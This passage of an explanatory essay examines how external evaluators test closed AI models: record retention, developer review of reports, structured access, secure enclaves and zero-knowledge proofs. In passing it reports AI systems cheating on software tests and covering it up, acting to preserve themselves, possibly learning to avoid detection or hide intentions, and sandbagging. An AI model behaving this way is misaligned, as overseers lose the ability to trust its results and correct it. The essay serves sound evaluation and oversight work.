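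Evaluators could measure the effect of time with little extra work by recording the date of each result and publishing how the model's best score changed from the first day to the last. If the score was still rising when access ended, the final figure was probably too low. The developer would have a good argument against extending access if the score had been flat for a week.

The deadline also applies only to the evaluator. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that users will have much more time with a model, as well as techniques that don't exist yet. The post argues that it would be unsurprising if they brought out dangerous abilities that an evaluator with shallow access had missed. This argument isn't evidence, but it is a reason to keep testing after release.

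### What can Ruth go back to afterwards?

Ruth may still have questions about her results when her access ends. Whether she can answer them depends on which records exist and who has them.

| What may disappear | What Ruth can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Her own transcripts | Score old runs by a new rule, look for mistakes in the test, or compare the model's behaviour with that of a later one |
| The developer's logs | Check which version answered and with what settings, or investigate an incident |
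| The tested version of the model | Repeat the test, add more runs, or try a new method |

Transcripts are the most useful records for correcting mistakes. Without them, METR couldn't have recalculated its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol to allow for cheating, which the model tried to cover up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI, the American institute, uses AI tools to find and fix cheating in its evaluations. These tools are improving quickly, so next year they might find problems in a transcript that looks innocent today.

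Comparisons over time also need old records. AISI reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4, as judged by an automated grader. If AISI later improves that grader, it can regrade the old transcripts only if it has kept them. With only the old scores, it couldn't tell whether a difference in the next model's score came from the model or the new grader. METR worries that future models may appear to behave better only because they have learned to avoid detection. Someone checking for this would want to read the old and new transcripts side by side.

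### Logs that only the developer has

Ruth's transcripts may not show everything that happened on the developer's side. If her scores drop suddenly on Thursday afternoon, she can't tell whether the model failed or the developer switched to a compressed version. She could find out from a log of the version and settings used for each answer. Brundage and colleagues mention a tool called stampr-AI that checks a model's "fingerprint" for such changes from the outside, but they describe it as an early effort.

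The developer's logs can also reveal problems that an evaluator missed, such as the break-ins that Anthropic found in its old evaluation runs. But evaluators still need their own copy, because a developer can erase the one it holds. OpenAI's engineers, for example, erased the search data of publishers who were suing the company.

Letting the developer keep these logs also carries a risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often refuse to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. If the next model is trained on Ruth's test questions, its score may rise because it has seen them before, and she will have to write a new test. It would be better for the developer to keep the logs for audits and incidents but promise not to train on them.

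### Can anyone repeat the test?

Even a complete set of transcripts doesn't let Ruth ask the model a new question. METR's investigators had this problem after the attack on Hugging Face, because they couldn't put the deactivated model back in the same situation to see what it would do.

Losing the tested version also wastes earlier work. Suppose Ruth gets 500 clean runs before her access ends, and the developer later agrees to 2,500 more. If the model is the same, she has 3,000 runs and a 95% chance of having caught the one-in-1,000 fault. If the developer has updated it, she has 500 runs of one model and 2,500 of another, and can't simply add them.

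Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend stable access, which lets evaluators keep using the same version of a model after the developer has replaced it. They argue that this also makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs. Instead of keeping an old model running all the time, a developer could store the weights offline and restart the model when someone needs to repeat a test, although the developer would then have one more copy to guard.

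Replication can fail even with the right version of the model. Brundage and colleagues say that small differences in the test software, or even in the timing of requests, can change the results substantially, and that public reports often leave out these details. Ruth should record her prompts, settings and software version even if nobody asks for them. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If a developer changes a model every month, a finding from last spring may be weak evidence about the version on sale now.

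### What do the contracts require?

It is hard to know how often evaluators have to delete their transcripts, because the contracts are usually confidential. No evaluator of a closed model seems to have complained publicly about this requirement. That could mean the requirement is rare or harmless, or that evaluators aren't free to discuss it.

To protect against model theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators have policies for storing and retaining transcripts securely, and that contracts require the destruction of data. They don't say how long evaluators should keep anything. They also recommend a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging. If a contract doesn't define that term, the ban could cover ordinary evaluation records, because honest evaluators save thousands of prompts and answers, just as someone copying a model would. A ban on using the records to train another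 model would be safer than a ban on collecting them.

There is a good case for deleting some material. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts can include information about specific pathogens, weaknesses in the model's safeguards, or the developer's methods. If a test shows that a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, the transcript may be close to instructions for making one. An evaluator that keeps everything from several developers for years also creates an archive that attackers would want to steal.

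But most transcripts aren't this sensitive. A record of a model failing to fix a spreadsheet doesn't need the same treatment as one about a virus, so a rule that destroys both is simple but not very sensible. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that aren't central to the result, and sending the riskiest material only to evaluators with strong security.

### Sealing records instead of destroying them

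Sealed storage could protect dangerous transcripts without losing them. Ruth would keep her scores, settings and harmless transcripts as usual. She would encrypt the rest and leave it with an independent custodian, much as an escrow agent holds the review computer under Delaware's court rules. She would also record a checksum, so that anyone who opened the files later could confirm that nobody had altered them. A thief could still steal the files from the custodian, but would need the key to read them.

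The custodian could delete the files after a fixed period, as long as the period isn't too short. The earliest evidence of the break-ins that Anthropic found in July was from April, so a 30-day limit would have destroyed it. The Northern District of California's model order starts its 60-day period at the end of the case rather than at the inspection, and an evaluation contract could likewise start the period when the developer withdraws the AI model. The contract could also pause the period during a dispute, so that nobody could win by waiting for the files to be deleted.

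The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what justifies opening the archive. A suspected security incident or a serious challenge to Ruth's findings should be enough. The developer might reasonably want a say in who reads the files, but it shouldn't be able to block access on its own, since the disagreement may well be with the developer.

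## What changes when the developer can watch the evaluator and approve the report?

Sealing Ruth's transcripts protects them after an evaluation, but it doesn't stop the developer from reading them while she works. Evaluators of closed models usually send their prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question and answer. Developers often also have a right to read the report before the public does.

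### What each side wants to hide

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that evaluators also have secrets, and that most plans for secure access ignore them. They define the conflict with sets. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*ₑ what the evaluator needs from the owner. If *P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ isn't empty, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide, and there is a privacy problem. The evaluator also has private information *P*ₑ, and the owner has requirements *R*ₘ. The problem is mutual when *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ isn't empty either.

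| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, design, training methods and data, details of safeguards, sometimes the exact version of the model | Assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits and keeps secrets safe |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods, scoring rules | The exact version, a copy without safeguards, word probabilities, internals, facts about training |

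The developer needs to know that Ruth isn't copying the model or leaving its secrets on an unlocked laptop. The easiest way to find out is to watch her, but that also exposes her test questions, which the developer doesn't need.

Some of the conflict in the other direction is also avoidable. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identification number. Ruth could then confirm that customers get the version she tested, and the number would reveal nothing about how the model works. She would still have to trust the developer to label its models honestly, at least until someone finds a practical way to prove cryptographically that the labels are correct.

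Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", promising not to keep their prompts. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise, or whether anyone could check that a developer honours it. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the promise didn't cover the connection that showed the model's reasoning. METR analysed reasoning from only 81 runs and hoped to cover all its main tests in future. It didn't say whether the lack of zero data retention was why it analysed so few. An evaluator with secret questions would have had to choose between making sure the developer kept no copy of them and seeing how the model reasoned about them.

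More ambitious proposals often have the same gap. Bucknall and colleagues criticise one in which the developer would read and approve all of the evaluator's code. Others keep the model on the developer's servers, which protects the weights but exposes the tests to the developer. This bias towards protecting the developer isn't surprising while evaluations are voluntary, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly written law could reverse the imbalance and force developers to accept poor security.

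### How a secret test goes stale

Suppose Ruth has 200 secret problems, and the model solves 40% of them. The developer's logs find their way into its training data, and the next model learns the answers to 50 of the problems. It is no better at the other 150. It now solves all 50 and 40% of the rest, which makes 110 out of 200, or 55%. If *c* is the share of problems the model has learned and *p* is its true success rate, the score is:

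*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

Ruth sees only the total, so she can't tell whether the model has become more skilled or has seen the questions.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, the developer would prefer a low score, so a low score is harder to trust than a high one. If the developer trained the model to fail or refuse those 50 problems, the score would fall to (1 − *c*)*p*, or 30%, even though the model would be just as good at finding security holes anywhere else.

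To check whether the model had already learned some of the old problems, Ruth can write 100 new ones of the same difficulty. If the model solves 40% of the new problems but 55% of the old ones, it had probably learned about a quarter of the old ones. But the new problems reach the developer's servers as soon as she uses them, and good security problems take experts a long time to write.

ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI reasoning, keeps some of its questions off commercial servers. Bucknall and colleagues report that its creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set instead of the fully private one. This keeps developers from seeing the private questions, but it also means that the leading closed models are never tested on them.

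A developer that knows the test method can also prepare without seeing any questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose software recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such clues, because it usually knows when a test is taking place. As another example, suppose Ruth scores a safety filter only on the share of dangerous requests it blocks. A developer that knows this can improve the score by blocking far more requests, including harmless ones.

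Evaluators may still have good reason to tell the developer about their method. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the developer could instead give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators sometimes rediscover what its staff already know. Ruth could also run her test in private first, then show the developer how it worked and repeat it with the developer's suggestions.

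### The questions evaluators might not ask

If Ruth suspects that the developer trained its model to look weak, the developer will be able to tell from the prompts she writes to check. She might save those prompts for the last day, or decide that they aren't worth an awkward phone call. Observers in source-code review rooms and the log of legislators' searches in the Epstein reading room could discourage people in the same way. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI evaluators hold back like this, and it would be hard to measure because there is no record of the prompts they decide not to run.

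Evaluators sometimes need privacy to check what a developer tells them. During METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic answered questions about how it had trained its models. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR privately contact them and other employees. The interviews were a good way to look for contradictions, but METR held only one before it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies.

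Confidentiality can also keep evaluators from sharing their findings with each other. METR needed permission to talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen in an early version of the same model, Claude Opus 4. If two evaluators each notice something slightly odd and can't talk to each other, both may dismiss it.

### Has a developer ever blocked a finding?

A confidentiality agreement covered everything in METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which asks readers not to regard the pilots as audits.

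Later agreements allowed METR to publish, with conditions. Lucas Sato of METR said that its public report on GPT-5 left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI, but that these omissions did not affect the conclusions or the tone. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, although OpenAI had the same legal right to block conclusions as it later had with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could freely publish anything based only on access the public now had.

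Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given a different answer, so Anthropic followed up with them. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. METR published this criticism, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review.

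This is good evidence that a developer with a veto may still allow criticism. But METR, relying on other evidence, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low and objected mainly to Anthropic's reasoning. A finding that the model was dangerous would have been a harder test of whether Anthropic would use its veto.

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows a developer's influence most clearly. OpenAI gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and METR edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone partly in response. METR also worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and it admits that this affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. In its earlier reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and on Anthropic's 2025 sabotage assessment, METR had said that the developer's review did not change their tone.

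METR stood by its substantive claims, so the edits don't show that it hid a finding, and they may well have made the report clearer and fairer. But emphasis affects how worried readers will be, and the public can't compare the final report with the earlier drafts.

METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one reason to please a developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to examine the next unreleased model. A commenter on METR's report blamed OpenAI, not METR, for the restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

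Publication can also take long enough to make a finding less useful. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements about the automated R&D section on March 25, 2026, and the review became public on May 8. Much of this time went into drafting and revision, and there is no sign that Anthropic was stalling. But METR had to point out that the review didn't apply to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

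None of these documents records a developer blocking a conclusion. That is only mildly reassuring, because a developer that blocked one could probably also stop the evaluator from disclosing that it had.

### Why developers want to watch and to read the draft

Logs help a developer notice someone distilling its model or using a version without safeguards in ways the contract doesn't allow. They can also expose accidents, like the break-ins Anthropic discovered in its old records. A developer that couldn't see an evaluator's activity would have to rely on the evaluator to notice and report such problems.

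Review before publication can keep a jailbreak or details of a pathogen out of a public report. METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property.

Talking to the developer before publication can also correct mistakes, including ones in the developer's favour. In 2025, Anthropic initially told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the reasoning of its Claude Opus 4 models during training. Such pressure matters because a model trained to produce acceptable reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic re-examined the training, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. If METR had published without asking, it might have repeated Anthropic's original claim.

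### How could both sides keep their secrets?

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. An intermediary who held the logs could tell the developer how many queries Ruth had sent and warn the developer if they looked like distillation, without revealing what she had asked. In an emergency, the intermediary could cut off her access and release the relevant records.

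This protects Ruth only if the developer can't keep a second log. Her prompts would still pass through the developer's servers unless the intermediary ran the model, and Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on cryptographic proof that a server's operator isn't recording prompts. The developer would also have to give up some control, and the intermediary could leak both sides' secrets. But even an imperfect version would make secretly copying her questions a clear breach of contract.

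Developers can also get some reassurance about an evaluator's security without seeing its tests. For METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an independent auditor examined the platform METR uses for evaluations. This type of audit covers the design of security controls at one point in time, so it can't show that staff followed them all year.

The contract could let the developer remove trade secrets and hazardous details from the published report and propose factual corrections, but not reject conclusions. METR wants developers to have only redaction rights, and its four-company pilot in early 2026 already worked roughly this way. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct errors without unduly influencing the findings.

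A deadline would prevent a developer from blocking a report by reviewing it slowly. METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after sending OpenAI a preliminary version, and its review of the automated R&D section 11 days after sending Anthropic the finished texts. Two weeks therefore seems long enough for most reports. If a security hole takes longer to fix, the evaluator can withhold those details and publish everything else.

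Narrow grounds for redaction still leave room for abuse, since a developer could call almost any fact about training a trade secret. A published statement of what the developer removed makes this harder. Anthropic marked each redaction in its 2025 sabotage report and asked METR, which had read the full text, to judge the redactions in public. METR considered their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable, and Anthropic added some information at METR's request. A regulator with the full text could make the same check without depending on Anthropic for future access.

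Evaluators can also show how a developer's response changed their work. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, but the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems in its own report. Readers could see the totals but not the earlier text. METR published two versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and of its review of the automated R&D section, one covering the report METR had received and one covering the expected revision.

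Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the review of the automated R&D section was under way. This is a very small concession for a developer, and it makes a veto much harder to hide, because people will ask what happened to the report.

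## Can evaluators run deep tests without holding the model?

Ruth can fine-tune a model or read its activations without a copy of the weights if someone else runs her test and sends back the result. The developer is the obvious choice to run it, but then it sees what she is testing, and she has to trust that it ran the test she asked for. The four arrangements below address these two problems to different degrees.

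| Arrangement | Who runs the model | What Ruth gets back | Tests it suits | Tests it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | The developer, behind an interface | Whatever the interface offers | Prompting, fine-tuning, reading selected internals | Anything the interface has no function for |
| Remote execution | The developer, using Ruth's code | Results the developer approves | Searches of training data, custom analysis | Secret tests, reading the material itself |
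| Secure enclave | Protected hardware, using a program both sides approved | Results both sides agreed on beforehand | Secret benchmarks, detectors on activations | Unplanned follow-up questions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer | An answer, with proof of how the developer computed it | Fixed tests with a clear score | Large models, open-ended work |

### Structured access

Structured access means letting people use a model through an interface that limits what they can do with it. Shevlane proposed it in 2022, and GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests special logins that give researchers deeper access than commercial users get. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) suggests giving researchers the minimum access sufficient for their work. According to *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024), the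 kinds of access Bucknall and Trager describe include sampling a model's answers and inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying the model.

To fine-tune a model this way, Ruth uploads solved security problems. The developer's servers train a copy of the model on them, she sends prompts to that copy, and the developer deletes it when she finishes. The weights never leave the servers. Since fine-tuning is probably the deep test Ruth needs most, a good interface may be enough, without new cryptography.

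Bucknall and colleagues warn that an interface can still leak a model's "hidden dimension" through the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Just before producing a word, a typical model has an internal list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden dimension, and its last layer turns them into a score for every word in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they are a fixed linear function of only *d* numbers, so every list of scores lies in a space of *d* dimensions. Someone who collects more than *d* complete lists of scores can find *d* by counting how many are linearly independent. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could deal with this risk, and that software might one day detect the systematic queries such an attack requires.

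### Searching training data without reading it

With remote execution, Ruth writes the test and the developer runs it. The non-profit OpenMined tried this with EleutherAI, an AI research group, on a private training set of more than 200,000 documents, and described the steps in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*. The evaluator received mock data, with the same structure as the real data but invented contents, to write and test a search program. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents, inspected the results and released a summary.

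The program searched for three fairly harmless biological agents, used as substitutes for more dangerous ones, and flagged roughly 60 documents. It did best with the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, where 79% of the documents it flagged were relevant and it found 79% of the relevant ones. For influenza, these figures were 21% and 57%.

The organisers could calculate these figures because they already knew which documents were relevant. Ruth wouldn't know, so she couldn't tell a search that missed 43% of the influenza documents from one that missed none. Many of the documents the program missed were about products and reagents. Someone discovered this by reading them, but the evaluator had only the summary. OpenMined suggests that a developer could release a few samples in such cases, and advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before they submit it.

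Remote execution also lets the developer see Ruth's code and, in its basic form, doesn't prove that the developer ran it on the right data. A developer could leave out the most embarrassing documents, and the summary would still look normal. OpenMined lists this as a problem for future work.

### How can an enclave prove what it ran?

A secure enclave is a protected area of computing hardware that encrypts its memory while it works, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. It can also prove which program it is running, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. As the enclave starts, it computes a checksum, or hash, of each layer of software and signs the list of hashes. This signed list is called an attestation, and anyone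 can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

Ruth compares the hashes with the ones she expects. To know what to expect, she or someone she trusts has to build the same software from its public source code and get identical hashes. Otherwise, she learns that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what it does.

Attestation proves that the enclave is running the approved code, but that code could still send Ruth's questions to the developer. Both sides therefore need to inspect the program, though the developer's software for running the model may itself be secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two tables of numbers, for example, can't send anything over a network.

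### A detector, from agreement to result

Suppose Ruth wants to know whether the model's activations look deceptive while it works on security problems. She uses a probe, which takes the activations *a* from one layer and computes a score, *w*·*a* + *b*. A high score suggests deception. Following the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, she could run it in an enclave like this:

1. Ruth and the developer agree on the model version, the layer and the output, which will be one score per problem.
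2. The developer gives her a mock model with the same interface but meaningless weights. She can check that her code runs, but not that the probe works, because *w* and *b* have to fit the real model's activations. Her program therefore has to train the probe inside the enclave, on examples she supplies.
3. One side rents the hardware and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but not to look inside.
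4. Each side requests an attestation that includes a new random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a fresh one. Each then checks the hashes.
5. Ruth uploads her encrypted problems and code, and the developer uploads the encrypted weights and its own code. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run.
6. The program trains the probe, runs the model on the problems, copies the activations and computes the scores.
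7. Ruth gets the scores, and the enclave deletes everything else and shuts down.

The probe reduces the raw activations to one score, and nobody takes away the activations themselves. If a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 two-byte numbers at each layer for every word, a 1,000-word answer produces 2 gigabytes of activations.

### How much slower is an enclave?

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested the technical part of this. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the think tank captured activations from GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave with eight GPUs. The enclave slowed the work by 33–38%, compared with about 5–7% for ordinary use of a model.

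Most of the difference comes from the tool that copies the activations. Normally, the software records the hundreds of operations needed to produce a word, and the graphics chip replays them after a single instruction. But a replay skips the code that copies activations, so the tool turns replaying off. The main processor then has to send each operation separately, and the enclave encrypts every message between the two chips.

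Turning off the replay slows jobs considerably even without an enclave. In one set of timings, a job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and an enclave. The job took three and a half times as long with the tool, and the enclave added 38% to that. A developer that already accepts the slowdown from studying activations therefore has little reason to refuse an enclave over speed. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave and has an interest in good results, but they are open about the slowdown and suggest turning off the replay only for the layers an evaluator wants to read.

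Enclaves without graphics chips are much less practical. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores outside it, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one.

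The design could, however, also let customers check that they are using the model that passed the audit, so the developer can't quietly substitute another version. The enclave publishes the audit result and a hash of the model in a public log, and customers can make the check if the developer also serves them from an enclave. Moving a commercial service into enclaves is a lot to ask, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service and a design by Anthropic as signs that running language models this way is becoming feasible.

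### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined tested an enclave with Anthropic and Britain's AISI. To keep the stakes low, they used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on the computation and approving it. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

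Google ran the first pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect, and announced it in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content. AVERI's test ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest models would need many chips working together.

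Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. This is a little too strong, because Google owned the model, provided the cloud computers, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for trusting an enclave, that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break it, is less reassuring when the cloud provider is the company the evaluator wants to keep out.

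AVERI also couldn't inspect all the code in the enclave, because rewriting Google's software to use only public functions would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. There is no sign that Google tried to read the prompts, and the pilot was a big improvement on sending them to Google's ordinary servers. Using another company's cloud next time would remove some of the remaining doubt.

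The pilot's main limitation for this question is that the evaluators only sent prompts and assessed the answers. It protected a black-box test of a secret model, while Pour Demain's experiment was a deeper test but had no developer's secrets to protect. Nobody seems to have published a deeper test that also protected a developer's secrets.

### What can still leak?

An enclave keeps its memory secret, but evaluation results have to leave it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that gives evaluators useful signals without exposing the weights, along with controls on all outputs.

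Limiting the amount of output protects the weights very well. If Ruth receives 10,000 scores, each a whole number from 0 to 100, she gets at most 10,000 × log₂ 101 bits of information, or about 8 kilobytes. The weights of a model like GLM-5.1 take up hundreds of gigabytes, so she couldn't extract them this way. But a single yes-or-no answer could tell her whether the model uses a particular design technique. To protect secrets that small, someone has to check what her code calculates as well as how much it sends.

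Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. If the secrets in a chip leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, an attestation proves nothing. The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed source, so outsiders can't rebuild them to check their hashes.

Researchers have also found indirect ways to spy on enclaves, so encryption doesn't always keep data hidden. In one attack on Intel's TDX, the computer's operator worked out a user's prompts by watching which parts of memory the software used as it split the text into tokens. AVERI's test of Gemini relied on TDX to hide its prompts, though this attack might not have worked there.

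Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. A cheat would then have to fool every system to get a false result accepted. But each system would hold a copy of the secrets, so a flaw in any one system could leak all of them. The added risk is worth taking for a developer whose result people doubt, but not for one that mainly fears theft.

### Proof without a trusted chip

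A zero-knowledge proof avoids trusting the chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment *c*, a code that ties it to one set of weights *W* without revealing them. Ruth supplies an input *x*. The developer runs the model, returns the answer *y*, and proves the following statement:

"I know weights *W* such that Commit(*W*) = *c* and *f*(*W*, *x*) = *y*."

Here *f* is the agreed computation. It could be the model's ordinary answer to a prompt, or the model followed by Ruth's probe, in which case *y* is the probe's score. Ruth can check the proof without learning anything about *W* beyond what *y* reveals. If *c* stays the same all week, she also knows the developer hasn't switched models.

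The proof shows that the developer did the arithmetic correctly, but not that *c* belongs to the model its customers use. Showing that would also require proofs for the customers' answers. The two auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues examined also let the developer see the whole test, so they protect the model but not Ruth's questions.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which was itself very slow. Charnock and colleagues think enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably both need to handle large computations more efficiently before people can rely on them at scale. For now, proofs look more suitable for occasional checks on small models than for a full evaluation of a leading one.

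### What if Ruth doesn't know the question yet?

Suppose Ruth's probe gives high scores on 30 problems. The model may be deceiving her, or the probe may be reacting to something harmless, like the double negatives that caused probe errors in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game. She wants to read those 30 answers, try another layer and rephrase a few problems, but she can't because she agreed to receive only scores and the enclave has shut down.

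If every change needs a new program, every change also needs a new approval. In the 2024 pilot, agreement and approval took nearly 27 minutes with everyone on the same call. At that rate, 40 small changes would take about 18 hours of meetings, and a company protecting a real secret would probably be slower. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must be online at the same time. Trask and colleagues, in their report on the Gemini pilot, also identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, rather than computing.

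Ruth can't get around this by pausing the program to look inside. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that enclaves disable debugging features because anyone using them to watch the program could also steal its secrets.

Remote searches of training data are just as limiting. Bucknall and colleagues note that a query can establish whether a dataset contains a particular text, which may be enough for a copyright dispute. But querying is a poor way to find harmful material that nobody has thought to look for.

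It would be better to approve a flexible program once. The program could accept any prompt, layer and set of training examples for the probe, with a daily limit on output. These are inputs rather than code, so Ruth could change them without changing the program's hash or calling a meeting. She would need a new approval only for a new method. The developer would have to accept more output, and so more risk of a small leak, but it could set the limit in advance.

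Some decisions, such as whether a strange transcript contains a trade secret, are too hard to write down as rules. *Auditor in a box* proposes putting a trusted language model in the enclave as an intermediary. The model could read the 30 answers and release the harmless ones to Ruth. But either side might try to manipulate it, and METR's experience with an AI assistant that missed data is a reason to check the model's work.

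Ruth could also do most of her exploring through an ordinary structured-access interface, using problems she doesn't mind the developer seeing. Once she knows which layer to read and which explanations to rule out, she can run her secret problems in the enclave. By then, she'll have a program that justifies holding a meeting to approve it.

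## Which inspection procedures protect secrets and keep a review rigorous?

An enclave can stop Ruth from copying a model's weights, but people still have to decide which tools she may bring, who may read her results and what happens when she finds something odd. Courts and parliaments have made such decisions for years, though some of their rules don't suit AI. A British centre that inspects telephone equipment is in some ways a closer match.

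### How far do the older practices apply to AI?

Martin, the software expert in the source-code room, could learn a lot by reading, because programmers write code partly for other people to read. Ruth mostly has to run the model to learn about it, because its weights are billions of numbers with no explanatory comments. Losing tools or time therefore hinders her more than him. But a ban on copying is easier to relax for her, because an ordinary transcript contains no part of the weights, while every page of code that Martin prints contains part of the secret. A developer can ban copies of the weights and still let her keep her results, except for hazardous text and collections of answers large enough to distill the model.

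Most AI evaluation is voluntary, so Ruth has no judge to turn to when a rule is unreasonable. But a contract could follow the Northern District of California's model order by setting a deadline for objections and requiring the developer to justify them. It could also name an arbitrator in advance.

In a lawsuit, each side's expert has a reason to attack the other's findings. That scrutiny is harder to reproduce in an AI evaluation, because the developer will look for mistakes in a finding that its model is dangerous, but nobody has the same reason to attack a reassuring one.

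The legislators' experience applies well to the documents that AI evaluators read, such as training records and internal safety reports, but not to testing a model, because legislators only read documents. Evaluators would benefit as much as the legislators would have from copying exact quotations into their notes, having a specialist beside them and keeping their search logs private. But an evaluator who finds something alarming can't read it out in a legislature, as Ro Khanna did with the names in the Epstein files.

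Even perfect court rules wouldn't be enough for AI, because a model, unlike source code or a draft treaty, might behave differently when someone is inspecting it.

### Thirty-eight people in Banbury

Huawei, a Chinese company, makes equipment for phone networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, it opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security problems in the products it sold in Britain. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre belonged to Huawei and had 38 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Clearance typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it.

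An inspector that belongs to the company it inspects has a conflict of interest, and the government took several steps to limit it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, approved the programme of work and reviewed the staff's technical competence. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy and members from government and the phone companies. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with budgets, hiring or reports. It found no major concerns in 2018, although it didn't judge the quality of the technical work.

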